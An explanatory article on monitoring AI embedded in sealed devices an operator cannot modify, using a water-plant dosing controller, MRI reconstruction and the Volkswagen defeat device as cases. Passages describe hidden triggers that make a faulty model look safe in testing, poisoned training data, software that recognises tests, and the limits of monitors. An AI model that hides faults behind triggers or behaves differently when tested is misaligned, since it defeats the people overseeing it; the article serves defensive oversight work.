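# Runtime monitoring of AI inside closed devices that operators cannot modify

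## What makes an embedded AI closed to its operator

Runtime monitoring means watching a system while it works, so that people can notice a fault and act before the harm grows. A company that runs its own AI service can record the model's inputs and outputs, and its engineers can examine the model itself when something looks wrong. But much AI now runs inside finished products, such as medical scanners, vehicles, household devices and the controllers that run factories and water plants. The organisations that use these products usually cannot see what the software is doing, and they cannot add monitoring to it.

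The *vendor* is the company that built the device and controls its software, model and updates. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the device and is responsible for its effects but did not build it, such as a hospital or a water company. *Firmware* is the software inside a device, which normally changes only when the vendor issues an update. A *closed device* is a product whose software the operator cannot read, change or add monitoring to. A device is closed relative to a particular party, so a scanner can be closed to the hospital that owns it and fully open to the manufacturer's engineers.

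The operator still has access to the *device boundary*, meaning every point where signals enter or leave the device. These points include the network port, the sensors, the power cable, any radio and the actuators (the pumps, valves or motors that the device drives). The operator also keeps ordinary control over the device and can set a target, press stop or unplug it.

### The dosing controller

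Suppose, for example, that a water plant buys a sealed controller to set its chlorine dose, which must be high enough to kill microbes but low enough not to harm the people who drink the water. Two sensors feed the controller, one measuring the flow of water and the other the chlorine that remains downstream. A built-in model calculates the dose, and the controller sends a setting to the dosing pump over the plant's own network. The protocol on that network has no encryption, so anyone with access to the network can read the command. The controller also connects to the vendor over the internet, and the vendor encrypts that connection.

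The pump's output is the flow multiplied by the dose. At a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour and a dose of 2 milligrams per litre, which equals 2 grams per cubic metre, the pump has to deliver 1,000 grams of chlorine an hour. The model chooses the dose and keeps changing it in response to patterns in the readings that a fixed formula would ignore. The plant's engineers can see that the setting went up at four in the morning, but they cannot see why or read whatever the controller sent to its vendor a minute earlier.

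### Where the model runs

Like the dosing controller, a magnetic resonance (MRI) scanner with AIR Recon DL carries its model on board. AIR Recon DL is a neural network from GE HealthCare that removes noise and false ripples from scans. GE's filing with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describes it as an optional feature of the scanner's own software, which a hospital switches on by buying a software key. According to Innolitics, a medical-software firm that republishes such filings, raw scanner data goes in and a reconstructed image comes out. Both steps happen inside the machine, so in routine use only the finished image leaves it.

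GE tested whether the network erases faint features by inserting small synthetic objects into the raw data of four brain scans before reconstruction, then measuring how clearly they appeared in the resulting images. A hospital that receives only finished images cannot repeat this test.

Other products send their data to a model in the vendor's cloud. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. According to the device description that Innolitics reproduces, a camera photographs the retina, and a program on the attached computer sends two images per eye over a secure internet connection to analysis software in a data centre. The software sends back a result. The clinic can keep copies of everything it submits, which gives it more to check than the MRI hospital has. But the model runs off-site, so the vendor could replace it without changing anything at the clinic.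 Industrial equipment is moving in this direction too. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes that some equipment now has built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

In the remaining arrangement, vendor software runs on a separate computer that sits on the operator's premises but that the operator does not administer. GI Genius, which marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, comes close to this. Innolitics describes it as a program called ColonPRO and a hardware module that staff connect between the endoscope's video processor and the display. According to Innolitics, the device takes in a standard video stream and outputs the same video with green boxes drawn over suspected lesions. Both signals travel over ordinary video connections, so a hospital could in principle record them and compare them frame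 by frame. The host computer counts as locked when the vendor keeps the administrator rights and the hospital cannot log in.

Products can mix these arrangements, and an operator may not know which one it has bought. The vendor of the dosing controller says the model runs on the device, but the encrypted link could still carry sensor readings out and doses back. The plant has no direct way to read that traffic and check.

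### Why the operator cannot add its own monitoring

The first obstacle is the software. To add logging to a program, an engineer needs a copy that can be read and altered, but vendors often ship firmware encrypted or deliberately scrambled. *PowerFuzz* (2026), a paper on finding bugs in firmware, explains that the usual tools fail in this case because they need the complete program, either to run it in an emulator or to insert measuring code into it. The researchers used the device's power consumption as a signal instead. This is a reasonable approach for a laboratory, but few water companies have the facilities to try it.

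Even with a readable copy, there may be nowhere to put a monitor. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, covers OT, the computers that sense or control physical processes such as pumps, grids and production lines. Designers size these machines for the process they control, which may leave no memory or computing power for security functions. Many older ones do not even log errors. Embedded AI probably makes the shortage worse. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) describes how engineers now prune neural networks and lower their numerical precision until they fit on hardware far weaker than a mobile phone. A chip that barely holds the model has little room for a recorder.

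Adding a monitor can also disrupt the live process. Many OT systems must respond within a fixed time, and an extra program that occupies the processor at the wrong moment can delay a command. Installation is also a risk, because the water plant cannot stop disinfecting while somebody installs a logger. NIST points out that operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, and that rebooting a component, the standard remedy in an office, is usually unacceptable.

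Safety certification adds a legal obstacle to the technical ones. A regulator approves a particular version of a product, and a modified version may need fresh approval. In the US, medical-device manufacturers must review, approve and document every design change, even one that needs no new submission, according to a GE clearance letter reproduced by Innolitics. GE went back to the regulator when it added a new network to AIR Recon DL. In aviation, IO+'s *If the steel survives the code* (2026) reports that technicians still load navigation data into the Boeing 747-400 from 3.5-inch floppy disks every month, because recertification would make a modern USB reader extremely expensive. The expense of recertification would probably also deter airlines from adding a monitoring program.

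Contracts can close a device to its operator just as effectively. NIST warns that some vendors' licences and service agreements forbid third-party security software, and that an operator that installs it without the vendor's approval can lose support. Sometimes only that vendor can service the device, so the operator could be left with no one to repair it.

Sometimes nobody is left to supply documentation for a device or sign a modified version of its firmware. Office computers last three to five years, while NIST puts the usual lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, with some systems running for more than 20. The engineer Kelvin Severin observes in *Your Equipment Is Not Getting Any Younger* (2025) that manufacturers go out of business or stop making parts over that span. A vendor can also stay in business but stop supporting a product. When Signify ended support for the first Philips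 Hue Bridge, a hub for household lighting, the device immediately lost its online functions, although IO+ estimates that the hardware could have lasted for decades.

Some of these obstacles are harder to overcome than others. A large buyer can negotiate over service terms, and enough money can pay for recertification, but encrypted firmware from a bankrupt company is harder to get around. For devices that cannot host their own protection, NIST recommends a compensating control, which is a safeguard placed somewhere else. It gives the example of putting a controller that cannot run anti-malware software behind a firewall that inspects the traffic. Monitoring an embedded AI from outside the device follows the same reasoning.

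### Old is not the same as closed

Whether a device is closed does not depend on its age, although people often call closed equipment "legacy". A controller from 1998 is open if the plant holds its source code and programming tools, and a scanner delivered last month can be completely closed.

Old devices tend to have weak security, which can be mistaken for openness. IO+ describes a supermarket that lost €100,000 worth of food after attackers reached its cooling controllers over the internet and set the temperature to 50 degrees. The controllers had factory passwords along the lines of "12345" and had received no security patches for years. But changing a setting requires much less access than reading the software or making it keep a record.

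Old equipment can also contain very new AI. *New Software. Old Hardware. Emerging Problems* (McNamara, 2026) reports that modern software now runs in products that went into service 30 years ago. Vendors can add AI to such equipment through updates. GE HealthCare's *MR image reconstruction with AIR™ Recon DL* advertises the network as a way to extend the life of an older scanner, and Imaging Technology News (2022) reported that the upgrade was available for the vast majority of the company's installed machines at the two common magnet strengths. GE estimates that more than 80 million patients have had scans using the network since 2020, a rough figure that assumes 20 scans a day per machine. The software also keeps changing, though a hospital's inventory may show the same scanner throughout. The FDA cleared a version with a new phase-correction network in December 2025, and its *510(k) Premarket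 Notification* (2026) lists another clearance on 13 August 2026.

AI can also arrive in a new part. In 2018 Siemens brought out a module with an AI chip that plugs into its existing S7-1500 industrial controllers and loads a trained neural network from an SD card. Such embedded AI need not be closed to its operator. A plant that trains the network and writes the card itself knows exactly what is running, though it may know nothing about the network if a machine builder supplies the card. Gagne (2026), in *Bridging The Gap From Legacy Hardware To Industrial AI*, recommends targeted retrofits and smart motor drives as a cheaper alternative to rebuilding a plant, which suggests that more AI will arrive one component at a time. An operator that wants to know where its AI is has to look at updates and spare parts, because the date on a machine's nameplate doesn't show what was added later.

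### How much access the operator has

Computer scientists describe access to a system as white-box, grey-box or black-box. The terms have loose meanings in much of the literature, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines them by the evidence an investigator can obtain after an AI system has caused harm. The weights in the table are the numbers a model learns in training.

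| Access | What the investigator holds | Typical investigator | What the findings can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, training data and training settings | The model's owner | A detailed account of the cause |
| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, records of the AI's actions and configuration, without weights or training data | A company that deploys another firm's model | A partial reconstruction, stated in probabilities |
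| Black-box | Inputs, outputs, timing and other visible behaviour | An outside regulator or incident team | Statements about behaviour, with low confidence |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm has logs and can establish that a corrupted document in the assistant's database does not explain the behaviour on its own. The regulator can show that the assistant behaves harmfully, but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused this.

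The operator of a closed device has only black-box access to the AI inside, because the operator has no logs, prompts or configuration. Dehghantanha and Homayoun base their access levels on evidence rather than role, so the operator is at the same level as a regulator who has just arrived. The financial firm has also deployed somebody else's model, but it has grey-box access, which they call the most common position in practice.

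The operator of an embedded AI may not see all of its inputs and outputs. A hospital sees the outputs of the AI in its MRI scanner but not the raw inputs. In a water plant whose sensors feed the controller directly, engineers know what the model received only if they split those signals or install a second set of instruments. In a vehicle, the computer and the brakes may share a sealed unit, so the operator might see only the car slowing down, not the input or the command. Black-box investigators also rely on probing, which means sending chosen inputs and watching the response. A hospital can scan a test object between patients, but feeding a false chlorine reading to a controller that is treating drinking water would be unsafe.

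A vendor can also update a model silently, in which case the system under examination is no longer the one that misbehaved. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties a behaviour to the exact model and configuration that produced it. Without such a record, the water plant cannot be sure that the same model set last month's doses and today's.

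However, the operator has one advantage over the regulator because it is there from the first day. Forensics begins after an incident, when some evidence is already gone. Investigators can recover network traffic, for example, only if somebody captured it at the time. The operator can copy traffic with a network tap for as long as the device runs. It also controls the physical process around the device, so the water plant can draw a sample and measure the chlorine itself without relying on the controller's reports.

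## What outside observation can and cannot establish

A monitor outside a closed device can observe only the signals that cross the device's boundary. Two internal behaviours are *indistinguishable* if they produce the same signals there, and no monitor at that boundary can tell them apart, however sophisticated its software. A monitor is a rule that turns a record of signals into a verdict, so identical records get identical verdicts, and the monitor raises an alarm for both behaviours or for neither.

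Suppose one version of the dosing controller raises the dose when the chlorine reading falls, while another raises it when the flow rises. In hot weather people use more water, and warm water loses its chlorine faster, so both versions could send the pump the same settings all summer. The plant's records would then not show which version it had bought. Another measurement might distinguish the versions, such as power use measured at the cable, if they draw different amounts.

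Real signals are noisy, so two behaviours often produce patterns of signals that overlap but are not identical. Statisticians measure the difference between these patterns with the *total variation distance*, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If the two behaviours are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible monitor picks the wrong one with probability (1 − distance)/2. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives this standard result from first principles. At a distance of 0.1, the monitor is wrong 45% of the time, barely better than guessing at random.

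### Faults that are bound to show

An operator who keeps watching is certain to detect some faults. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995), by Meera Sampath and colleagues, defines this idea precisely. It describes a system as a sequence of events, such as a valve opening or a pump starting, and an observer sees only some of them. A fault is *diagnosable* if there is a number n such that, once the fault has occurred and n more events have followed, every sequence of events that fits the observed record contains the fault. The record must therefore rule out every fault-free explanation, and the same n must hold for every occurrence of the fault.

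An overdose at the water plant can meet this standard. Suppose the dosing controller doubles the chlorine dose from 2 to 4 milligrams per litre while the flow stays at 500 cubic metres an hour. Operators see the command to the pump rise from 1,000 to 2,000 grams an hour. The command alone doesn't prove an overdose, because dirtier water might need the larger dose. But if the water does not use up the extra chlorine, the downstream sensor will read high. If the water takes 20 minutes to reach the sensor, and the sensor reports every minute, the high reading will appear within about 21 minutes.

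This depends on a working sensor. If the sensor is stuck at a normal reading, an overdose and a correct dose give the same record. A high reading shows only that the water contains too much chlorine, which a faulty pump could also cause. If the pump is at fault, the command would still be 1,000 grams an hour, so the plant can tell the two causes apart by comparing the command with the reading.

Suppose the model has learned to raise the dose whenever the flow rises. The fault is present from installation, but all summer the doses are correct, and a sound model would have left the same record. However large n is, the plant can go through n more events without the flow rising for some other reason, so the model's reliance on flow is not diagnosable. The plant might discover the fault when a main bursts in January and the flow rises while the water is cold, but by then the overdose has happened.

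The plant could change this by flushing its mains on a cold day every winter while an engineer watches the chlorine. The fault would then have to show within a year. Diagnosability depends on how people design and run a system as well as on the fault itself. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) points out that engineers often design the controller separately from the system that diagnoses faults, and proposes designing the two together. The operator of a closed device cannot do this because the device is already designed, but can still add its own sensors.

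### How long a rare trigger can stay hidden

Other faults appear only when a particular kind of input arrives. Srivastava studies how well testing can estimate the harm from such a fault when the tester sees only outputs. In the paper's mathematical model, the AI contains a hidden switch that each input sets to 0 or 1. Inputs that set the switch to 1 are *triggers*. On all other inputs, the faulty AI gives the same outputs as a safe one, so a tester cannot tell the two apart until a trigger arrives.

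Triggers occur with a frequency of at most ε in testing and at least δ in use, where δ is larger than ε. The switch does not have to be deliberate. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contains very little snow, bought by someone in a snowy region.

A *passive evaluator* draws m random test inputs, looks at the outputs and estimates the average harm the AI will do in use. Let L be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for either the safe AI or the faulty one is at least:

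(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The second factor is the chance that m tests include no trigger when triggers occur with frequency ε. The safe AI and the faulty AI then produce identical results, so the evaluator must give both the same estimate. Their true harms differ by at least δL, so that estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of them. An evaluator who cannot tell the two apart makes this error half the time, which is why δL is divided by 4.

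Suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 1 in 10 inputs in use. If triggers always make the faulty AI cause the maximum harm of 1, and nothing else causes harm, its true average harm in use is 0.1, while the safe AI's is 0. The chance of seeing no trigger in 1,000 tests is about 90%, and the expected error in estimating the average harm is at least 0.023.

Letting the tester choose the inputs does not help in the worst case. Srivastava constructs AIs whose triggers are scattered so randomly that each new input hits one with probability ε, whatever the tester has learned so far. Real triggers are probably easier to guess, since a tester who suspects snow is a trigger can test in snow. Srivastava says that the bounds describe worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

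A simpler calculation gives the number of observations needed to meet a trigger at all. The chance of missing it m times in a row is (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−mε), so ln(1/η)/ε observations are enough to meet it with probability at least 1 − η (eta). For ε = 1/10,000 and η = 0.05, that is about 30,000 observations, because ln(20) is about 3. Srivastava states in the theorem that detection "requires" this many, but proves only that this many are enough. The difference is negligible here, because the exact minimum is 29,956 and the formula gives 29,958.

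| Trigger frequency | Observations for a 95% chance | Observations for a 99% chance | Time for 95% at one observation a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 47 | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,958 | 46,052 | 21 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,574 | 460,518 | 208 days |

The times in the last column are too short for a water plant. The formula assumes independent observations, but two doses a minute apart respond to nearly the same conditions. If the trigger is a kind of weather, the plant gets perhaps one independent observation a day, and 30,000 of them would take 82 years.

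By the same arithmetic, if the plant has seen no bad dose in 30,000 independent observations, it can be 95% confident that triggers are rarer than 1 in 10,000, but it cannot rule them out. This assumes that it would have recognised a bad dose.

### Why access to the inside changes the result

The lower bound depends on the safe and faulty AIs giving the same outputs except on triggers. Their internal states may still differ, and an evaluator with white-box access can look for the hidden switch directly. Srivastava models this with a *probe*, a test that uses the AI's internals to detect whether the switch is on. The probe's quality, γ (gamma), is its accuracy when the switch is on plus its accuracy when the switch is off, minus 1. A perfect probe scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.

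According to the theorem, an evaluator can estimate the harm to within r, with a failure probability of at most η, by collecting (18/(γ²r²)) × ln(12/η) samples from testing and as many again from use. The trigger frequency ε does not appear in this formula, so the number of samples needed no longer depends on how rare the trigger is in testing. For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases, with r = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the evaluator still needs about 15,400 samples of each kind.

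Part of this advantage comes from the theorem's other assumptions rather than from internal access. The white-box evaluator gets samples from real use, which the passive evaluator never gets, and the probe's accuracy is assumed to be already known. The proof also uses all 15,400 test samples to estimate harm on triggers, although at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 only one or two of them would be triggers. The general argument for internal access seems sound, but the exact sample count is less reliable.

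### Watching the device in use

An operator has no probe but can watch the device in use. The lower bound for passive evaluators is discouraging because inputs in pre-deployment tests may differ from those that come later. A runtime monitor avoids this mismatch by sampling the deployment itself, so it encounters triggers at their deployment frequency δ instead of their test frequency ε. If it snows on one trip in ten, 30 trips give about a 95% chance of encountering snow, even if the test data contained none.

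Triggers that are also rare in use still take a long time to appear. When one arrives, the monitor has to see the bad output and identify it as bad. Srivastava's main results assume that a safe AI and a faulty one never give the same output on a trigger, which makes bad outputs easy to identify. At the water plant, a dose of 2.3 milligrams per litre could be a mistake or a sensible response to warmer water. The engineers might need to test a water sample or check the dose against a second model to decide which. If they recognise only one bad dose in five, they need about 150,000 observations instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of catching one.

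Runtime monitoring also detects the fault later than a successful test would have. By the time the first trigger occurs at the plant, the controller has already sent the bad dose to the pump.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with a hidden switch of this kind, in closed engine software that contained no AI. Regulators test new cars on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car still while its wheels turn. The car follows a set pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The pattern is public so that independent laboratories can repeat the test, which means manufacturers also know exactly what the test looks like. The main American version lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles, according to *How They Did It*, an analysis of the software by Contag, Li and colleagues.

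*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports emissions measurements from three diesel cars on the road. The researchers worked at West Virginia University under contract to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation. They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on motorways, in cities and up and down hills in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

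Their report calls the cars A, B and C. Car A emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and car B 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies these two as Volkswagens. Car C generally met the limit, except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the allowed amount.

On the standard test in a California state laboratory, however, cars A and B stayed below the limit. Cold starts could not explain the difference, because the researchers began the road tests with warm engines, which normally produce less nitrogen oxide. They had also scanned each car's engine computer beforehand and found no fault codes, so an operator relying on the device's own diagnostics would have found nothing wrong.

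The laboratory and the road team both measured tailpipe emissions, and neither looked at the software. Their results differed because the driving conditions differed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that the software turned the full emissions controls on only during tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal standard. About 590,000 cars sold in the US had this software.

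In Srivastava's terms, the trigger was ordinary driving, which never occurred during the standard test, so repeating that test would not have exposed the fault. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure.

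The road measurements showed that the cars broke the limit in use, but not why. Thompson and colleagues suggested an ordinary chemical explanation for part of the problem. Car A emitted even more while burning soot out of its exhaust filter, possibly because the catalyst that stores nitrogen oxides had filled up. The researchers limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested.

Regulators had to establish the cause. In *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) says that the university's results raised questions and that CARB and the EPA then investigated. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation.

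Contag and colleagues later worked out the mechanism from the firmware, helped by technical documents that had circulated among car-tuning enthusiasts. They checked 926 firmware images and identified 406 potential "defeat devices", as such software is legally known. In their view, it is nearly impossible to discover a defeat device through black-box testing during the test itself.

The case was unusually well suited to outside measurement because the law set a numerical limit and the researchers could check compliance with instruments that did not depend on the car. The water plant is in a similar position because it can draw its own samples. A hospital has no such number to check when its MRI software smooths away a faint lesion.

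### Inferring hidden risks with CENTRY

The Volkswagen researchers could detect the excess emissions from outside but could not locate the cause. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that would try to both detect a problem in an AI system and locate its cause. The monitor observes only the AI's inputs and actions, and from these it estimates three hidden risks that change slowly, one each from the AI's data, its hardware and the model itself.

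The monitor predicts what the AI will do next. When the AI acts, the monitor calculates the *surprise*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to that action. It then updates its estimates of the three risks and intervenes if one exceeds its limit. It also learns from each new interaction.

Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an AI assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The assistant usually answers cautiously, and the monitor assigns only a 4% probability to a confident answer with no sources. Such an answer has a surprise of −ln(0.04), or 3.22, above the chosen threshold of 2.5. When one appears, the monitor rates the data risk at 0.977, against a limit of 0.3, while the hardware and model risks stay below their limits. It then blocks a poor-quality source of documents and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may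 give a confident answer.

All the numbers in this example are invented, including the risk estimates, which Banerjee and Raju assume rather than calculate from data. They have not yet tested CENTRY in experiments, and each of its mathematical guarantees holds only under its own conditions.

Some of those conditions would be hard for an operator to meet. CENTRY needs access to both the inputs and the actions, which rules out the MRI scanner, whose raw data never leaves the machine. It can identify the source of a risk only if problems in the data, hardware and model leave different traces in the record, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that they may not. If the dosing controller sends an excessive dose, for example, either poor training data or a failing chip could have produced the command. All such inference is weaker when a system can shape its visible behaviour, because the record may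 then contain only what the system reveals.

One of the theorems puts an upper limit on the average delay before the monitor detects a lasting rise in risk. But it assumes that the monitor has the size of the underlying change from the moment it happens. The operators of a water plant would not know that anything had changed if the vendor updated the model without telling them.

Banerjee and Raju also warn that "Surprise is not a risk label". An unexpected action may be harmless, and a dangerous action may cause little surprise. For example, the controller that relies on flow would raise the dose after a burst main, just as it had done all summer whenever the flow rose.

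The water plant could still use part of the method without the vendor's help. If it split the sensor signals, it could predict each dose and measure the surprise. Finding the cause would be harder because CENTRY would have to learn from past cases with known causes, which a vendor is more likely to have. CENTRY also relies on an outside interface that can restrict or reconfigure the AI's data, hardware or model. The plant can stop the controller or change its target, but it cannot replace the training data.

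## Where an outside observer can measure

The water plant can measure the dosing controller from outside in six places. Each place gives a different part of the picture.

| Place | What the plant can record | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plant network | Each setting sent to the pump, and when | The reason for the setting |
| Internet cable | Packet sizes, times and destinations | The encrypted content |
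| Sensor wiring | The flow and chlorine readings that reach the model | How the model uses them |
| Power cable | How hard the electronics are working | Which calculation they are doing |
| Air around the case | Radio transmissions and stray emissions | Most of their content |
| Pump and treated water | How much chlorine reached the water | Why the controller chose that amount |

### Copying network traffic

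*Passive monitoring* means observing copies of signals at the device boundary without sending anything to the device. On a network, the copies can come from a tap, which is hardware fitted into the cable, or from the switch the cable plugs into.

An optical tap is a splitter in a fibre-optic cable that passes part of the light on to its destination and sends the rest down a second fibre to a recorder. The splitter has no electronics, so it needs no power and cannot crash. But it dims the signal. An even split leaves the receiver with half the light, so a link that was already weak may start to lose data.

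Copper cables are harder to split. At gigabit speeds, both ends transmit over the same wires at once, so an electrical tap needs power to receive each signal and send it on. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026) still recommend taps for critical parts of an industrial network, because the network keeps running if the tap loses power. Fitting either kind of tap requires unplugging the cable. NIST advises operators to use in-line probes during planned downtime, since the probes can briefly disconnect equipment.

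The alternative is a *mirror port*, also known as a SPAN port. An engineer configures the switch to copy the traffic from one port to a spare one, which is connected to a recorder. Most managed switches include this feature, and nobody has to touch the cable. However, the copy is less reliable. A gigabit link can carry one gigabit a second in each direction, but a gigabit mirror port can send only one gigabit a second in total. If the link is 60% full in both directions, the switch has 1.2 gigabits to copy each second, and it discards the excess once its buffer is full. *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* (2024) models a switch that gives copies a lower priority than the originals. This protects the pump's commands but leaves gaps in the record when the network is busiest.

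A mirrored record can have other defects. According to *A proposed architecture for network forensic system in large-scale networks* (2015), mirror ports leave out corrupted packets, so the record would not show a failing cable. *Duplicate detection methodology for IP network traffic analysis* (2013) explains that a packet crossing two monitored ports appears twice, which can set off an alarm based on traffic volume.

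Zhang and Moore (2007), in *Traffic Trace Artifacts due to Monitoring Via Port Mirroring*, measured these distortions by putting a fibre splitter between two switches, setting one switch to mirror the same link, and capturing both copies with synchronised clocks. They then searched the mirrored copy for every packet that the splitter had caught. Mirroring changed the timing and order of packets and lost some, even on lightly used links.

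Most of this matters little for the dosing controller. A delay of microseconds makes no difference to a pump setting that lasts for minutes, and the controller sends too little traffic to fill a mirror port on its own. A tap is the better choice if the plant wants to study the fine timing of the encrypted vendor link. NIST cautions that both methods, especially mirror ports, can slow the industrial system.

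Whichever method the plant chooses, a broken recorder and an idle network both produce an empty file. The plant can tell them apart by checking that traffic it expects every minute is still arriving.

The monitoring computer is also a risk, because an attacker who takes it over could use it to reach the controller. A *one-way link*, or data diode, prevents this by putting a transmitter on the controller's side and only a receiver on the monitoring computer's side. *Challenges in the capture and dissemination of measurements from high-speed networks* (2013) describes a simple version, in which an optical splitter feeds a capture card that has no laser and so cannot transmit.

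The receiver on a one-way link cannot request that a lost packet be resent. Engineers can number the packets so that gaps are visible, and they can send important data twice. The plant could put a one-way link between its tap and its monitoring computer, but not on the controller's vendor connection, because an encrypted session needs replies.

### Why scanning can upset a controller

Passive monitoring reveals only the devices that communicate while it is running. An *active scan* finds the others by sending packets to every address and using the replies to identify devices and services. Active scans are routine in offices but can disturb machinery in industrial plants.

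A 2005 report from Sandia, a US national laboratory, describes two incidents involving a ping sweep, the simplest kind of scan. In the first, on a network that controlled nine-foot robot arms, an arm on standby swung round by about 180 degrees when the sweep began. In the second, a sweep meant only to list the devices in a chip factory froze a production system and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers.

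These cases are old, but some equipment of the same age is still in service. *A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools* (2022) describes tests of Nmap, a common scanning program, on an industrial controller. Certain ordinary options put the controller into a failure state that lasted until someone switched it off and on again. The vendor could not reproduce the fault and said the product had reached the end of its life, although it was still in wide use.

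*Efficient Passive ICS Device Discovery and Identification by MAC Address Correlation* (2019) explains that extra packets can also make devices with strict timing behave unexpectedly. A small controller may use the same processor to answer a scan and to run the physical process. For this reason, the scanner described in *Network Scanning and Mapping for IIoT Edge Node Device Security* (2019) waits 100 milliseconds between ports. At that pace, checking all 65,535 ports on one device would take almost two hours.

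NIST recommends testing scanning tools on offline equipment first and scanning during planned outages where possible. It also suggests scanning a replica, but a plant with only one dosing controller has no spare to scan. A scan would have little benefit in any case, because it might reveal the controller's services and firmware version but not how its model chooses a dose.

### Reading commands and images

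Many industrial commands are easy to read once the plant has a copy of the traffic. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common, treats a device as a set of numbered registers, each holding a value from 0 to 65,535. To change a setting, a controller sends a code for the operation (6 means "write one register"), the register's number and the new value. Over an ordinary network, a code 6 command takes 12 bytes, not counting the packet's outer headers, and the receiving device confirms it by returning the same 12 bytes.

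Suppose the unencrypted protocol on the plant's network is Modbus and the pump keeps its rate in register 40. In the earlier example of a doubled dose, the value written to it would go from 1,000 to 2,000, and a monitor could read that change directly. But nothing in the message identifies register 40 as the pump rate or gives its unit, grams an hour. If the vendor's manual doesn't provide these details, engineers can compare register values with the pump's measured output until they find the match.

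Basic Modbus also does not authenticate the sender of a command. NIST notes that many sensors and actuators have no means of authentication, so an intruder could forge or replay their data. An excessive setting in the record could therefore have come from another machine impersonating the controller.

Hospitals use DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images. A scanner sends each image to the hospital's archive with labelled fields that include the patient's identity, the type of scan, the manufacturer and often the software version. AI products can also return findings through DICOM, for example as a marked-up image or a structured report. DICOM supports encryption, but if a hospital does not encrypt its internal traffic, a network tap can capture complete images and results.

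The hospital already has the finished images in its archive, so a tap mainly adds their timing, any failed transfers and anything the scanner sends elsewhere. A change in the software version field could also reveal an unannounced update. The recordings contain patient data, so they need the same protection as the archive.

Encrypted traffic is harder to use. NIST suggests collecting it before encryption or after decryption, but for the dosing controller's vendor link, those points are inside the sealed case and in the vendor's data centre. The plant has only *traffic metadata* (packet sizes, times, directions and destinations), but it can still use this to infer some of what the device is doing.

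### Measuring the process directly

A command records what the controller requested, and the pump's reply confirms only that the request arrived. To measure how much chlorine the pump delivered, the plant needs an instrument independent of both devices, such as its own flow meter on the chlorine line.

Sandia designed a system that uses this approach to detect false data from solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for the grid. The system polls the inverters every second and compares their reports with data from a separate measuring system. The separate measurements are passive, but the polling is not, because it sends requests to the inverters.

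The plant can copy the controller's inputs in a similar way. Many industrial sensors report a reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, which a signal splitter can repeat for a second recorder. The splitter should keep the original circuit working if it fails, because a break would cut off the controller's reading. With both the readings and the pump commands, the plant can check whether similar conditions still lead to similar doses.

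### What a network tap misses

A network tap records only the traffic on its own cable. The dosing controller's model can run without sending any packets until it has a result. In a modular controller, even the result may stay inside the controller. For instance, Siemens's AI module plugs into the same rack as the main controller and exchanges data with it over the *backplane*, the internal connection between modules.

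Sandia Lab News (2016) describes WeaselBoard, a small card that plugs into an industrial controller's backplane and monitors it for illicit traffic. It could help a plant whose controller has a free slot, but it can't be installed in the dosing controller, which is sealed.

Many older instruments use serial lines, which connect devices directly, without IP addresses. NIST says that network scanning does not work on these lines and that automatic mapping tools find only devices on IP networks. Engineers may have to trace the cables by hand and fit a listen-only connection to each cable.

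Radio links are the hardest to rule out. A cellular modem inside the controller would give the vendor a second connection that bypasses the plant's network. NIST warns that maintenance equipment may contain radios that can connect to two networks at once, and it advises operators to study the vendor's documentation. Some support agreements include a modem for the vendor's use, so removing it could mean renegotiating the contract. A radio receiver beside the case might detect a transmission, but a modem might transmit for only a few seconds a month, on frequencies that nearby phones also use.

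### Power draw and emissions

Power use is an indirect measure of a processor's activity. A chip draws current when its transistors switch, so it usually uses more power when it is busier. Clark, Ransford and Fu (2012) point out that computers now use less power when idle, which makes their activity easier to detect. The changing currents also produce weak electromagnetic emissions. An antenna close to a chip can pick up mainly that chip's emissions, and a sensitive one may work from a few metres away, but other electronics add noise.

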